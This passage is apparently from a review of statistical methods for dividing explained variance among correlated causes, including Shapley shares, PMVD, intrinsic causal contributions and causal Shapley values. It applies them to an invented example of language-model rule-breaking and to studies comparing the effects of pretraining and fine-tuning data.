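*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to rare failures with many possible causes. It replaces Y with a variable that is 1 when a system fails and 0 otherwise. If failures occur once in 10,000 runs, simple random sampling needs about a million runs to estimate even the failure rate to within 10%. Earlier methods for dividing the variance of such failures typically handled fewer than ten correlated inputs. The new method starts from a single set of failure cases and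 compares the distribution of the inputs among failures with their overall distribution. It then averages over sampled orders of the inputs and calculates an error bound from the same cases.

The method is intended for aerospace and nuclear systems. A log of a language model's rule-breaking answers would be a similar kind of data, but the method assumes that the same inputs always give the same output. A model that chooses its words partly at random meets this condition only if the auditor treats the random numbers as another input.

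### A factor with no effect can still get a share

Suppose S has no effect on rule-breaking, so its coefficient is 0 instead of 0.4, but its correlation with D is still 0.6. D and S together explain 0.25 of the variance, all of it through D. When S enters first, it explains 0.3² = 0.09 because it is correlated with D. When it enters after D, it adds nothing. Its Shapley share is the average of these two values, 0.045, and D gets the remaining 0.205.

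Researchers have named this result "Shapley's joke". It doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies only to a factor that adds nothing to *any* coalition, and S adds 0.09 to the empty coalition. The axiom concerns what a factor adds to a prediction, but a developer would want to know how the factor affects the model.

Grömping argues that whether such a share is a mistake depends on the causal graph. If D causes S and S does nothing, as in this case, S should arguably get zero. But if the coefficients are swapped, so that D has a direct effect of 0 and S has an effect of 0.5, and the arrow from D to S keeps its coefficient of 0.6, then D affects Y only through S. D's regression coefficient is zero, but adding one standard deviation of D would raise Y by 0.3. D's Shapley share is 0.045, the same as S's share in the original case. A rule that gave zero to every factor with a zero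 coefficient would correctly give S nothing in the original case, but it would miss D's indirect effect in this one.

### Copies of a factor change everyone's share

The shares also depend on how the analyst chooses to list the factors. Suppose an auditor measures the rule-breaking stories in the pretraining data with two classifiers whose scores are practically identical, and enters both scores as separate factors. The models are the same and the explained variance is still 0.74, but there are now four players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive what happens. S now enters before both versions of D in only a third of the orders, instead of half, so its share is

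0.49/3 + 0.1024 × 2/3 = 0.2316

Each version of D gets 0.2092. Together they get 0.4184, compared with 0.3538 when D was a single factor. With ten versions, D's total would rise to about 0.51 and S's share would fall to 0.14. Without falsifying any measurement, an auditor could make pretraining look more important by describing it in more detail than fine-tuning.

This is a practical danger for language models, because researchers can divide a pretraining dataset into any number of overlapping topics and sources, while a fine-tuning stage may appear in the analysis as one number. The usual remedy is to treat a group of related factors as a single player. Grouping the two classifier scores this way restores the share of 0.3538. Researchers still have to choose the groups, and they should do so before they see the shares.

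### Methods that give idle factors nothing

In 2005, Barry Feldman proposed another average over orders, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), which weights the orders unequally, depending on the data. An order gets a high weight if its later factors add little once the earlier ones are present. If a factor's coefficient is zero, only orders that put it last get any weight. It adds nothing in that position, so its share is zero.

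In the invented example, the orders in which D precedes S get a combined weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.16) = 0.61. The shares are then

- for D, 0.61 × 0.5476 + 0.39 × 0.16 = 0.396
- for S, 0.39 × 0.49 + 0.61 × 0.1024 = 0.254
- for P, 0.09

These also add up to 0.74. The Shapley method splits the covariance term of 0.24 equally, then moves some variance from the larger share to the smaller. PMVD splits that term in proportion to the squared coefficients and makes no such transfer.

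PMVD works only for linear regression. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to functions of any form. Proportional marginal effects are never negative and add up to the whole variance. They are zero for any input that isn't needed to compute the output, even if it is correlated with inputs that are. In one of the paper's examples, Y = X₁ + X₂, and a third input, X₃, is correlated with X₁. If the correlation is 0.6, the Shapley shares of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 41%, 50% and 9%, while their proportional marginal effects are 50%, 50% and 0%.

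These methods would give a zero share to pretraining data that act only through fine-tuning, even though changing the data would change the behaviour. Coleman (2022) makes a similar point in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, noting that PMVD rules out some causal structures that LMG allows. He recommends LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction, because a factor with a zero coefficient doesn't improve a prediction that already uses all the others.

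PMVD estimates are also less stable. In Grömping's simulated regressions with four factors and 500 repetitions per setting, PMVD shares varied distinctly more than LMG shares when the factors were positively correlated. This is expected because PMVD sets its weights using estimated coefficients, which correlation makes uncertain. When two inputs are almost perfectly correlated, their shares can depend heavily on those coefficients. Suppose Y = X₁ + 3X₂ + X₃, all three inputs have a variance of 1, and the correlation between X₂ and X₃ approaches 1. Herin and colleagues' formulas give X₂ and X₃ Shapley shares of 47% each, but proportional marginal effects of 85% and 9%. The 85% is informative if the coefficient of 3 is a known feature of a simulation, but would mean little if an analyst had to estimate that coefficient from models in which X₂ and X₃ almost always move together.

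PMVD also faces practical obstacles. According to Coleman, it is unclear whether any sampling shortcut can work for it, and a US patent covers the software.

Herin and colleagues suggest calculating both kinds of share. If a factor has a substantial Shapley share and a proportional marginal effect of zero, it predicts the outcome only through its correlation with other factors. The comparison does not show whether the factor causes those others or is only correlated with them, so it would not distinguish the useless S from the D that acts through S.

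### What the axioms leave open

Kumar and colleagues argue that the uniqueness proof does not establish Shapley shares as the correct measure of each cause's importance, as supporters often suggest, because axioms for dividing a team's earnings may not suit the explanation of a model. They mainly object to additivity, an axiom that two game theorists called "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Adding two games rarely has a clear meaning when the games are statistical predictions, but without this axiom other divisions become possible.

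Herin and colleagues describe a way to derive the formula without additivity, from efficiency and "balanced contributions". Balanced contributions means that the presence of S must change D's share by the same amount as the presence of D changes S's share. In the invented example, D would get 0.5476 without S and gets 0.3538 with it, a loss of 0.1938. S falls from 0.49 to 0.2962, also a loss of 0.1938. PMVD uses ratios instead of differences, so the shares of D and S are in the same ratio as their last-in shares, about 1.56 to 1. Both rules are coherent ideas of fairness, but causes aren't parties to a sharing agreement, and we can't determine mathematically which rule suits them.

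Many of Kumar and colleagues' other criticisms concern a related use of Shapley values, in which the worth is a model's prediction for one case and the players are the features of that case. The analyst must decide how to treat features outside the coalition. They can average over real cases that match the known features, but this gives credit to features the model doesn't use if they are correlated with features it does use. Alternatively, they can fill in the missing features independently of the known ones. Unused features then get no credit, but the model must make predictions for combinations that were absent from its training data, and those predictions may be meaningless. Researchers have exploited this weakness to build models that discriminate on real cases while their Shapley values look fair.

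We have the same choice when dividing variance. If we treated the factors as independent, each would get its squared path coefficient instead of its Shapley share.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports more striking failures for single predictions. It counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set that guarantees the prediction. Some relevant features have a Shapley value of zero, while some irrelevant ones have nonzero values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs, there are functions whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A relevant feature can get zero for a single prediction because its positive and negative contributions cancel, but this can't happen with shares of explained variance, because contributions to those are never negative. An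 idle factor can still get credit for explained variance, as the 0.045 for S shows.

### Predictive information as a legitimate target

Kumar and colleagues are most convincing when they warn against using Shapley values to choose an action. In their example, a score equals 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around 0 with a variance of 1. The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Any change in x would lower that person's score, but the positive Shapley value might lead them to think that raising x further would help. Variance shares give even less information about direction, since a share of 0.35 could belong to a factor that increases rule-breaking or to one that prevents it.

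D's share of 0.3538 also differs from the amount by which the variance falls when a regulator equalises D, which was 0.49 under a common plan. Grömping adds that an intervention may change the correlations among the factors, and therefore the shares.

A Shapley share has an exact meaning as a measure of information. Suppose an auditor wants to predict how often different models break rules, and developers disclose D, S and P one at a time in random order. On average, learning D reduces the variance of the auditor's prediction error by 0.3538. An auditor who doesn't know which of the three will become available has good reason to rank them by Shapley share.

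If the goal is prediction, it makes sense for S to receive a Shapley value above zero even if it has no effect on rule-breaking. S is correlated with D, so an auditor who learns S before D can better predict the model's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers see such credit as an advantage, because it can expose a proxy. For example, a lender's model may not use race but still discriminate through postcodes, and a measure that ignored every indirect connection would miss this.

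The disagreement therefore arises from different purposes. The Shapley share is enough for forecasting behaviour from partial information, but anyone who wants to change behaviour needs to know the total effect of the proposed change. Grömping allows that when there is no agreed causal model, factors with large shares are natural candidates for intervention. A developer could use the shares to choose which factors to vary in a retraining experiment, then use the experiment to measure the size of the effect.

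## How the causal order changes each cause's share

D's Shapley share of 0.3538 gives equal weight to the orders in which D enters before S and those in which it enters after. That is reasonable for someone who doesn't know how the two factors are related. Developers usually know more, for instance that a model's pretraining ended before its fine-tuning began. Several methods use such knowledge of the causal graph to divide the variance that D and S share, and their results can differ greatly from the Shapley shares.

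### What each cause adds of its own

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) separates what a variable adds to an outcome from what it only passes on from its own causes. Suppose three authors each add a section to one document. The second receives the first author's section, adds another and sends both to the third. Replacing the second author's file with a blank page would remove two sections from the final document, so the file's total effect is two sections, although the second author contributed only one of them.

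*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a relay race. A runner who receives the baton ten seconds late and hands it over ten seconds late has added nothing to the team's delay. Similarly, a factor's intrinsic contribution is the variance it adds to the outcome beyond what it inherited from its own causes.

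The calculation has three steps:

1. Write each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own. The noise term stands for everything else that affects the variable, and the noise terms are independent of one another.
2. Substitute these equations into one another until the outcome depends on noise terms only.
3. Divide the variance of the outcome among the noise terms, and credit each part to the variable where that noise enters.

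Suppose D causes S in the invented example. D has no causes in the graph, so it consists entirely of its own noise, N_D. The equation for S is S = 0.6D + N_S. D accounts for 0.36 of the variance of S, which leaves N_S with a variance of 0.64. Substituting both into the equation for Y gives

Y = 0.5N_D + 0.4(0.6N_D + N_S) + 0.3N_P + e = 0.74N_D + 0.4N_S + 0.3N_P + e

There is no covariance term, because the noise terms are independent. Each one contributes its squared coefficient times its variance:

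- for D, 0.74² × 1 = 0.5476
- for S, 0.4² × 0.64 = 0.1024
- for P, 0.3² × 1 = 0.09
- for e, 0.26

These add up to 1. The coefficients 0.74 and 0.4 are the total effects of D and S, so in a linear graph a factor's intrinsic contribution is its squared total effect times the variance of its own noise.

Janzing and colleagues call this a causal measure because it matches a "structure-preserving" intervention, in which the experimenter draws S at random from the values that developers normally choose for a given D. This keeps all the correlations as they were, whereas setting S to the same value in every model would break its link with D. The variance in Y that comes from the draw is the intrinsic contribution of S.

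The intrinsic contribution measures where differences originate, so changing a factor can still have a substantial effect when its contribution is small. If every developer chose S from D by a fixed formula, S would have no noise of its own and its intrinsic contribution would be zero, but raising S by one unit would still raise rule-breaking by 0.4.

### The example under three causal graphs

If the arrow runs from S to D instead, S consists of its own noise, and D = 0.6S + N_D. The same steps give S a share of 0.7² = 0.49 and D a share of 0.5² × 0.64 = 0.16.

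The developer's plan may also cause both factors. If it does so with equal strength, each path coefficient from the plan is √0.6, or about 0.77, and the noise terms of D and S each have a variance of 0.4. The plan affects Y through both factors, so its share is (0.5 + 0.4)² × 0.6 = 0.486. D's share is 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.10, and S's share is 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.064.

| Why D and S go together | Plan | D | S | P | e |
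|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D causes S | – | 0.5476 | 0.1024 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| S causes D | – | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| A plan causes both | 0.486 | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

All three graphs fit the same measurements of D, S, P and Y. Under the third graph, an unmeasured variable accounts for most of the explained variance. The assumption of equal strength hardly affects this result. The two path coefficients only have to multiply to 0.6, and the plan's share stays between 0.48 and 0.55 for every pair with that product.

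With two correlated factors, the ordinary Shapley share is the average of the first two rows: (0.5476 + 0.16)/2 = 0.3538 for D, and (0.1024 + 0.49)/2 = 0.2962 for S. It averages over two causal orders, of which at most one is correct, and neither is correct if a plan causes both factors. The Shapley share still measures predictive information, but an auditor who reports 0.3538 as the part of the variance that pretraining data caused is wrong under all three graphs.

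If S means the fine-tuning itself, timing rules out the second row, but D may still affect S, share a cause with it, or both. D's share can then range from 0, if the plan fully determines the data, to 0.5476, if the plan has no effect.

Intrinsic contributions also solve the problem of idle factors, which Shapley shares and proportional marginal effects did not. The Shapley share was 0.045 both for an S with no effect on rule-breaking and for a D that acts only through S. Their intrinsic contributions are 0 and 0.3² = 0.09, respectively. Saha and colleagues prove that a factor with no causal effect on the outcome has an intrinsic contribution of zero, however strongly it correlates with factors that do have an effect.

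### Entering the factors in causal order

The figures for the first two graphs are the amounts that D and S add to the explained variance of a regression when the cause enters before its effect. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, explain that if the graph has no hidden common causes, an analyst can enter the factors in causal order and read off the intrinsic contributions without estimating any noise terms. Grömping was willing to accept order-dependent shares in this rare case, where the factors have a natural order.

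A hidden common cause does not necessarily invalidate every share, and Saarela and Karvanen check each one separately. A share has a causal meaning if the factors already in the regression block every non-causal route between the new factor and the outcome. Suppose an unmeasured plan causes D and S, and the analyst enters D first. D's share of 0.5476 does not meet this condition, because the route from D back to the plan and forward through S is open. The 0.1024 that S then adds does meet it, because holding D fixed blocks the route from S through the plan and D. Among models with the same D, the remaining differences in S cause that much variance. This is larger than S's intrinsic contribution of 0.064 because some of those differences come from the plan.

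Sometimes an analyst has good reason to enter an effect before its cause. Saarela and Karvanen give a healthcare example, in which researchers ask whether social groups receive different treatment when their clinical condition is the same. Group membership affects clinical condition, but the condition has to enter first because doctors may legitimately base treatment on it. In the invented example, if D causes S and S enters first, D adds 0.16. This is the variance that D's direct effect produces among models with the same fine-tuning, and a lab that intends to keep its fine-tuning fixed may well want this number. The 0.49 that S gets in the same analysis has no causal meaning, since part of it is due to D.

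If the graph does not order two factors and they play similar roles, Saarela and Karvanen would combine them instead of averaging over their orders. The joint share of D and S is 0.65 whether D causes S, S causes D, or a hidden plan causes both. An auditor who only needs to compare training with prompting can report that figure without settling which graph is right.

### When the noise terms interact

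Noise terms can interact even though they are independent. Suppose a model shows the behaviour only if it has both D and S. Half of the models have D, and S is present in 80% of the models with D and 20% of those without it. The variance of the behaviour score is then 0.24. If D causes S, the noise of D alone accounts for 0.16 of this variance, the noise of S alone for 0.04, and their interaction for the remaining 0.04.

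Janzing and colleagues split the interaction between D and S by Shapley averaging over the noise terms, which gives D a share of 0.18 and S a share of 0.06. The arrow from D to S stays in place throughout, so this averaging does not mix competing causal graphs as the ordinary Shapley share does. Entering the factors in causal order instead gives D 0.16 and S 0.08, because S enters last and gets the whole interaction.

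Janzing and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the averaged version. One is that shares can change when the analyst drops an intermediate variable. Suppose a tenth of models have D, a tenth of those also get S, and a tenth of the models with S break a rule because of a chance event. No model gets S without D. The behaviour requires all three noise terms, so each gets a third of the variance. An analyst who has no record of the fine-tuning must leave S out, and its noise then merges with the chance event. Two noise terms remain, and D's share rises from 33% to 45% although the models are the same. In causal order, D gets 0.9% with or without S in the graph, which is a tiny share for a cause the behaviour never occurs without.

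The other weakness is that different structural equations, which state how a variable's value follows from its causes and its noise, can fit the same data but give different shares. Suppose half of the models have D, half of the models break a certain rule, and the two facts are unrelated in the data. If chance alone determines which models break the rule, D's share is zero. But D might instead reverse the outcome chance would have produced, so that models that would have obeyed the rule break it and models that would have broken it obey. The data would look the same, but every model's behaviour would depend on D, and Shapley averaging would give D half of the variance.

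As with the recanting witness, a lab could tell these two possibilities apart only by training pairs of models from the same seed, one with D and one without.

When the analyst has only observed data, Saha and colleagues recommend averaging only over orders that respect the graph, because those data are then enough to calculate every share. Plecko and Bareinboim rely on a similar result when they divide the non-causal part of an association among common causes. However, the causal-order version gives D a share of zero under both equations above, so it would miss an influence that reverses every model's behaviour. Saha and colleagues consider the two versions suited to different contexts.

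### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Other researchers have added causal knowledge to the Shapley formula. Their methods mostly explain one prediction at a time, so they divide a score instead of a variance. For example, a model with D = 1 and S = 1, tested at average pressure, has an expected behaviour score of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, while the average score over all cases is 0. Each method assigns a share of the 0.9 to each factor.

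In the ordinary calculation, the worth of a known factor is the average score of the cases that share its value. Cases with D = 1 average 0.74 and cases with S = 1 average 0.70. D adds 0.20 when it comes second and S adds 0.16, so averaging over both orders gives D a share of (0.74 + 0.20)/2 = 0.47 and S a share of (0.70 + 0.16)/2 = 0.43.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep this worth but use only the orders that put known causes before their effects. This requires dropping the symmetry axiom, which would make two factors with identical information share the credit equally even if one is known to cause the other. If D causes S, D enters first and gets 0.74, and S gets the remaining 0.16. An asymmetric value measures how much a factor adds to the forecast once its own causes are known. The method does not need a full causal graph, and it uses all possible orders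 for factors whose order is unknown.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders but defines worth as the average score if someone *set* the factors to their values. A factor's causal Shapley value is the change in that average from setting the factor, averaged over the orders in which someone could set them all. If D causes S, setting D to 1 gives an average score of 0.74, but setting S to 1 gives only 0.40, because S has no effect on D. Averaged over both orders, D's share is 0.62 and S's is 0.28.

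| Shares of 0.9 for D and S | Ordinary | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D causes S | 0.47 and 0.43 | 0.74 and 0.16 | 0.62 and 0.28 |
| S causes D | 0.47 and 0.43 | 0.20 and 0.70 | 0.35 and 0.55 |
| A hidden plan causes both | 0.47 and 0.43 | 0.47 and 0.43 | 0.50 and 0.40 |

Only the causal values are correct in the last row. When a plan causes both factors, setting one doesn't change the other, so each factor gets only its direct effect. The asymmetric values are the same as the ordinary ones because there is no causal order between the factors. An analyst who ordered the factors by date, with pretraining first, would be even further off, giving D 0.74 when setting it would change the score by only 0.50. According to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), observing and setting give the same asymmetric values when the causal graph is known,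 so the error comes from leaving the plan out of the graph.

Frye and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any feature when age, sex, race and native country had to enter before education, marital status and the other features. Its value rose because sex predicts several of the later features that the network uses.

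They also reversed the causal order on purpose, to test for discrimination in two invented sets of university admissions. In both, men were admitted at a much higher rate than women (62% against 38% in one, 64% against 36% in the other). In the first set, gender affected admission only through the applicant's choice of department. In the second, it also acted through unrecorded referrals that favoured men. When department was entered before gender, gender's value was zero in the first set and positive in the second. Ordinary Shapley values could not reveal this difference.

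Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values are fragile. Suppose a prediction is 1 exactly when two independent yes-or-no inputs differ. When the prediction is 1, each input has an ordinary value of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from one input to the other, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, although neither the data nor the prediction has changed. Causal values stay at 1/4 each. Heskes and colleagues still see a case for asymmetric values when causes follow one another in a clear order in time, as training stages do.

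The choice changed how their model's predictions of daily bicycle rentals were explained. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October and 6,200 for a day in December, both at around 13°C, which is cool for October and mild for December. Values that ignore the links between features attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal values gave credit to both season and temperature.

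In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) also derive Shapley values based on setting factors, starting from axioms for causal contributions, and work out when an analyst can estimate these values without running an experiment. None of these methods discovers the graph. The software described in *shapr* (2025) calculates both asymmetric and causal values, and its users must supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, they must also state which groups of factors have a hidden common cause. In the example, that statement determines whether D gets 0.50.

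### Giving the credit to arrows

A share for each factor still hides the route by which the factor acted. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, therefore assign credit to the arrows of the graph. If D causes S, the model with D = 1 and S = 1 inherits 0.6 of its S from D and has 0.4 from the noise of S. Compared with a model in which everything is 0, the arrows carry

- 0.50 from D directly to Y
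- 0.24 from D to S
- 0.16 from the noise of S to S
- 0.40 from S to Y

The credit that enters S, 0.24 + 0.16, equals the credit that leaves it. The arrows out of D add up to its total effect of 0.74, and the separate arrows show how much of that is direct. The method shows which routes carried a difference to the outcome, which is useful if a route may disappear, for example because the lab is about to replace its fine-tuning team. When effects interact, the method averages over the orders in which changes can travel through the graph.

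Wang, Wiens and Lundberg applied Shapley Flow to a model that predicted survival from the health records of 9,932 people. For one person aged 40, compared with a reference person aged 35, the ordinary Shapley value of age was negative, as if being older lowered the risk of death. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so in the orders where magnesium was added before age, adding the true age reduced the predicted risk. Shapley Flow and asymmetric Shapley values both identified age as a risk factor, because they always add age before magnesium.

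With linear models, Shapley Flow recovered the direct and indirect effects without error, while ordinary and asymmetric Shapley values got at least one of them wrong. This result checks the arithmetic more than it tests the method, because the researchers supplied the graph that defined the correct answer. Shapley Flow requires a complete causal graph, and the researchers describe the one they drew for the health records as an oversimplification. For released language models, a complete graph would have to include the developers' plans, which outsiders can rarely see.

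## Testing the roles of pretraining and fine-tuning data

Researchers have both compared released models and trained new ones on chosen data to find out how much of a behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

### Regressions on released models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 models from five families on 192 short passages. In each passage, a character puts an object in one place and a second character moves it, with or without the first one watching. The model then completes a sentence about where the first character thinks the object is. The models favoured the correct place 56% of the time on average. The best model reached 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people.

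The regression on model size, training tokens and instruction tuning had an R² of 0.44. Only size was statistically significant, with a coefficient of 0.08 and a standard error (the typical error in an estimate from a limited sample) of 0.02. This result does not show that the other two factors have no effect, because correlated factors make a regression less precise. For standardised variables, the standard error of a coefficient is about

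√[(1 − R²) / ((n − k − 1)(1 − r²))]

where n is the number of models, k is the number of factors, and r² is the fraction of this factor's variance that the other factors predict. With 41 models, three factors and an R² of 0.44, the standard error is 0.12 if the factors are uncorrelated. A true coefficient of 0.4, the strength of S in the invented example, would then be significant in about nine samples out of ten. If the other factors predict 80% of the factor's variance, the standard error rises to 0.28, and the same effect would be significant in fewer than three samples out of ten.

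The factors overlapped in this sample. The Pythia models, for example, were trained on far fewer tokens than the newer families, and all were base models without instruction tuning. The published coefficient and standard error imply a last-in share for size of about 0.24, although rounding makes that figure very approximate. Tokens and instruction tuning would then explain about 0.20 of the variance in a regression without size, even though neither was significant when size was included.

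The sample also contains less information than 41 independent models would, because models in one family share much of their pretraining data and many of the 41 are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. An ordinary regression treats them as independent, so its standard errors are probably too small.

Size causes a similar problem for researchers who try to reduce many test scores to a few underlying capabilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to results from a public leaderboard. Standard factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human abilities, produced one dominant factor that seemed to be mainly a proxy for language model size. Kearns then used a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. The dominant factor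 disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on new tests better than an existing method based on size and performance trends did.

### A causal graph of hidden capabilities

Jin and colleagues dealt with a different common cause, the base model. They had scores on six tests for the 4,576 leaderboard models, and could identify the base model for 3,360 of them. Their causal analysis used over 1,500 models. It compared only models with the same base, so differences in pretraining could not create a correlation between capabilities. The method has three steps:

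1. For each base model, find combinations of test scores that vary independently among its fine-tuned versions.
2. Look for three hidden capabilities that produce the test scores by the same linear formula whatever the base model. Each capability may depend on earlier capabilities and on one independent source of its own.
3. Try every way of matching the sources to the capabilities, and keep the one that best satisfies these conditions.

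The resulting graph starts with a general problem-solving capability, which affects instruction following. Both can affect advanced mathematics. The strength of these effects depends on the base model. One more unit of general capability raises instruction following by 2.76 units in models based on Llama-3-8B, and by 1.5 to 2.0 units in the other three groups (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B).

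Instruction following also has the largest source of its own, with a standard deviation of 24 units in the Llama-3-8B group, compared with about 4 to 6 for the other two capabilities. Jin and colleagues infer that fine-tuning can change instruction following more easily than general ability. They also fitted a curve that predicts scores on BBH, a test of general reasoning, from pretraining compute and whether a model had been fine-tuned. The curve explained 57% of the variance, and fine-tuned models scored slightly lower at equal compute.

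The data seem to fit the graph well. In the worst of the four groups, an average of only 4% of the variation in a capability's own source came from the sources of other capabilities. However, the researchers reached this figure by leaving out a fifth base model, Qwen2-7B, and they had already excluded three common base models whose scores followed different patterns. The method also assumes that the relationships are linear and that the sources are not normally distributed.

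The direction of the arrows also depends on the assumption that each independent source acts directly on only one capability. A developer who fine-tunes on instructions and mathematics together would raise both scores, and the method would represent this as an arrow from instruction following to mathematics.

To test that arrow, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models directly on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and measured the change in percentage points:

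| Base model | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +38 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +19 | +3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +47 | −1 |

The small gains in the two Qwen models agree with the graph, in which the arrow is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama-3-8B did not improve at mathematics despite getting much better at following instructions, so the evidence for an arrow for Llama is weak. Gemma-2-9B was not among the four base models in the graph. The leaderboard's instruction-tuned models, excluding those specialised in mathematics, scored higher at mathematics on average than the models in this test, but their training may have covered more than following instructions.

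The method compares only models with the same base, so it cannot show how much the choice of base model affects a behaviour. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that varies the base model and the fine-tuning data separately.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data of two models

OLMo-7B's developers fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. T5-11B's developers fine-tuned it on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The base model and the fine-tuning data are therefore perfectly correlated in these two released models.

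Itzhak and colleagues removed this correlation by fine-tuning each base model on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning. They used three seeds for each of the four combinations of model and dataset, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 cognitive biases. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each. They added the other two because the released OLMo and T5 models tended to show them in opposite directions.

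They then treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and asked whether the points grouped better by base model or by fine-tuning data. One measure was the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. The last column below comes from a check on six other models, based on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

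| How the models were grouped | One score per bias | One score per scenario | Llama2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By an algorithm given only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model did at least as well as the algorithm's grouping and clearly better than grouping by fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning data make only minor adjustments. All the silhouette scores are low, though. The points for models with different base models were about 12% further apart than those for models with the same one (1.327 against 1.183). For fine-tuning data, the difference was about 4%.

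The random seed also affected the bias scores. The standard deviation of a bias score across three seeds averaged 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the combination, while accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU varied by 0.01 or less. Three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averages over the three seeds correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the released OLMo and T5 models, so some of the pattern persisted when the seed changed.

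### Variance shares that add up

The experiment's design makes it easy to calculate variance shares, which silhouette scores don't provide. Each base model appears equally often with each dataset, so the two factors are uncorrelated. This means there is no covariance term, and it doesn't matter which factor enters a regression first. Itzhak and colleagues published the scores for every seed, which is enough to do the calculation.

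Take the halo effect, in which one good trait improves a judgement of everything else about a person or product. Multiplied by 100, the average scores were:

| | Tulu-2 | Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| T5 | 0.7 | 11.0 |

On average, the OLMo models scored 15.33 points higher than the T5 models, and the Tulu-2 models scored 4.33 points higher than the Flan models. These differences are the main effects. Using Tulu-2 instead of Flan raised the score by 19.0 points in OLMo but lowered it by 10.3 points in T5. The interaction is half the difference between these two changes, or 14.67 points.

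When a factor divides the models into two equal groups, its variance is the square of half the difference between them. The same rule applies to the interaction. The variance of the halo score therefore consists of

- for the base model, (15.33/2)² = 58.8
- for the fine-tuning data, (4.33/2)² = 4.7
- for the interaction, (14.67/2)² = 53.8
- for the seeds, 22.7, the average variance within the four combinations

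These add up to 140, the total variance among the 12 models. The base model accounts for 42% of it, and the interaction for almost as much. An analyst who reported only the main effects would attribute 3% of the variance in the halo effect to the fine-tuning data and might ignore the data, although changing it moved the score by 10 points or more in both base models.

The same calculation for other biases gives very different results. The last row adds up the variances of all 32.

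| Bias | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Interaction | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 71% | 1% | 0% | 28% |
| Loss aversion | 1% | 68% | 2% | 29% |
| Halo effect | 42% | 3% | 38% | 16% |
| All 32 biases | 20% | 13% | 11% | 56% |

The framing effect, in which an answer depends on how a question describes the same facts, came mostly from the base model. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, came mostly from the fine-tuning data. The base model contributed more to 18 of the biases, the fine-tuning data contributed more to 13, and the two tied on one.

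Even the 20% is partly due to chance, because two groups of six models would differ somewhat even if the base model had no effect. After subtracting the amount expected from seed variation, the base model accounts for about 13% of the variance, the fine-tuning data for 6%, the interaction for 4% and the seeds for 77%. If we averaged over very many seeds, the base model would account for 54% of the remaining variance, the fine-tuning data for 28% and the interaction for 18%.

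The base model had more influence than the fine-tuning data, as Itzhak and colleagues found. But its share was only about twice as large, and most of the differences between individual models came from the seed. A developer who wants to know why a particular model has an unusual bias score should retrain it with another seed before looking for an explanation in the data.

### How far the cross-tuning result applies

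The base-model effect can't be attributed to pretraining data alone, because other differences between T5 and OLMo could also affect the biases. T5 has 11 billion parameters and OLMo has 7 billion. T5 reads the prompt with one part of its network and writes the answer with another, while OLMo uses a single network for both. Isolating the effect of the data would require pretraining the same architecture on two datasets, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

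The share of variance attributed to the fine-tuning data depends on which datasets the experimenter picks. Flan and Tulu-2 differ in format, but both are broad collections meant to make a model more useful. Replacing one of them with a dataset full of examples that favour the status quo would probably have produced a larger effect, and comparing two random halves of Tulu-2 would have produced almost none. Lewontin made the same point about the choice of environments, and it applies equally to the choice of the two base models.

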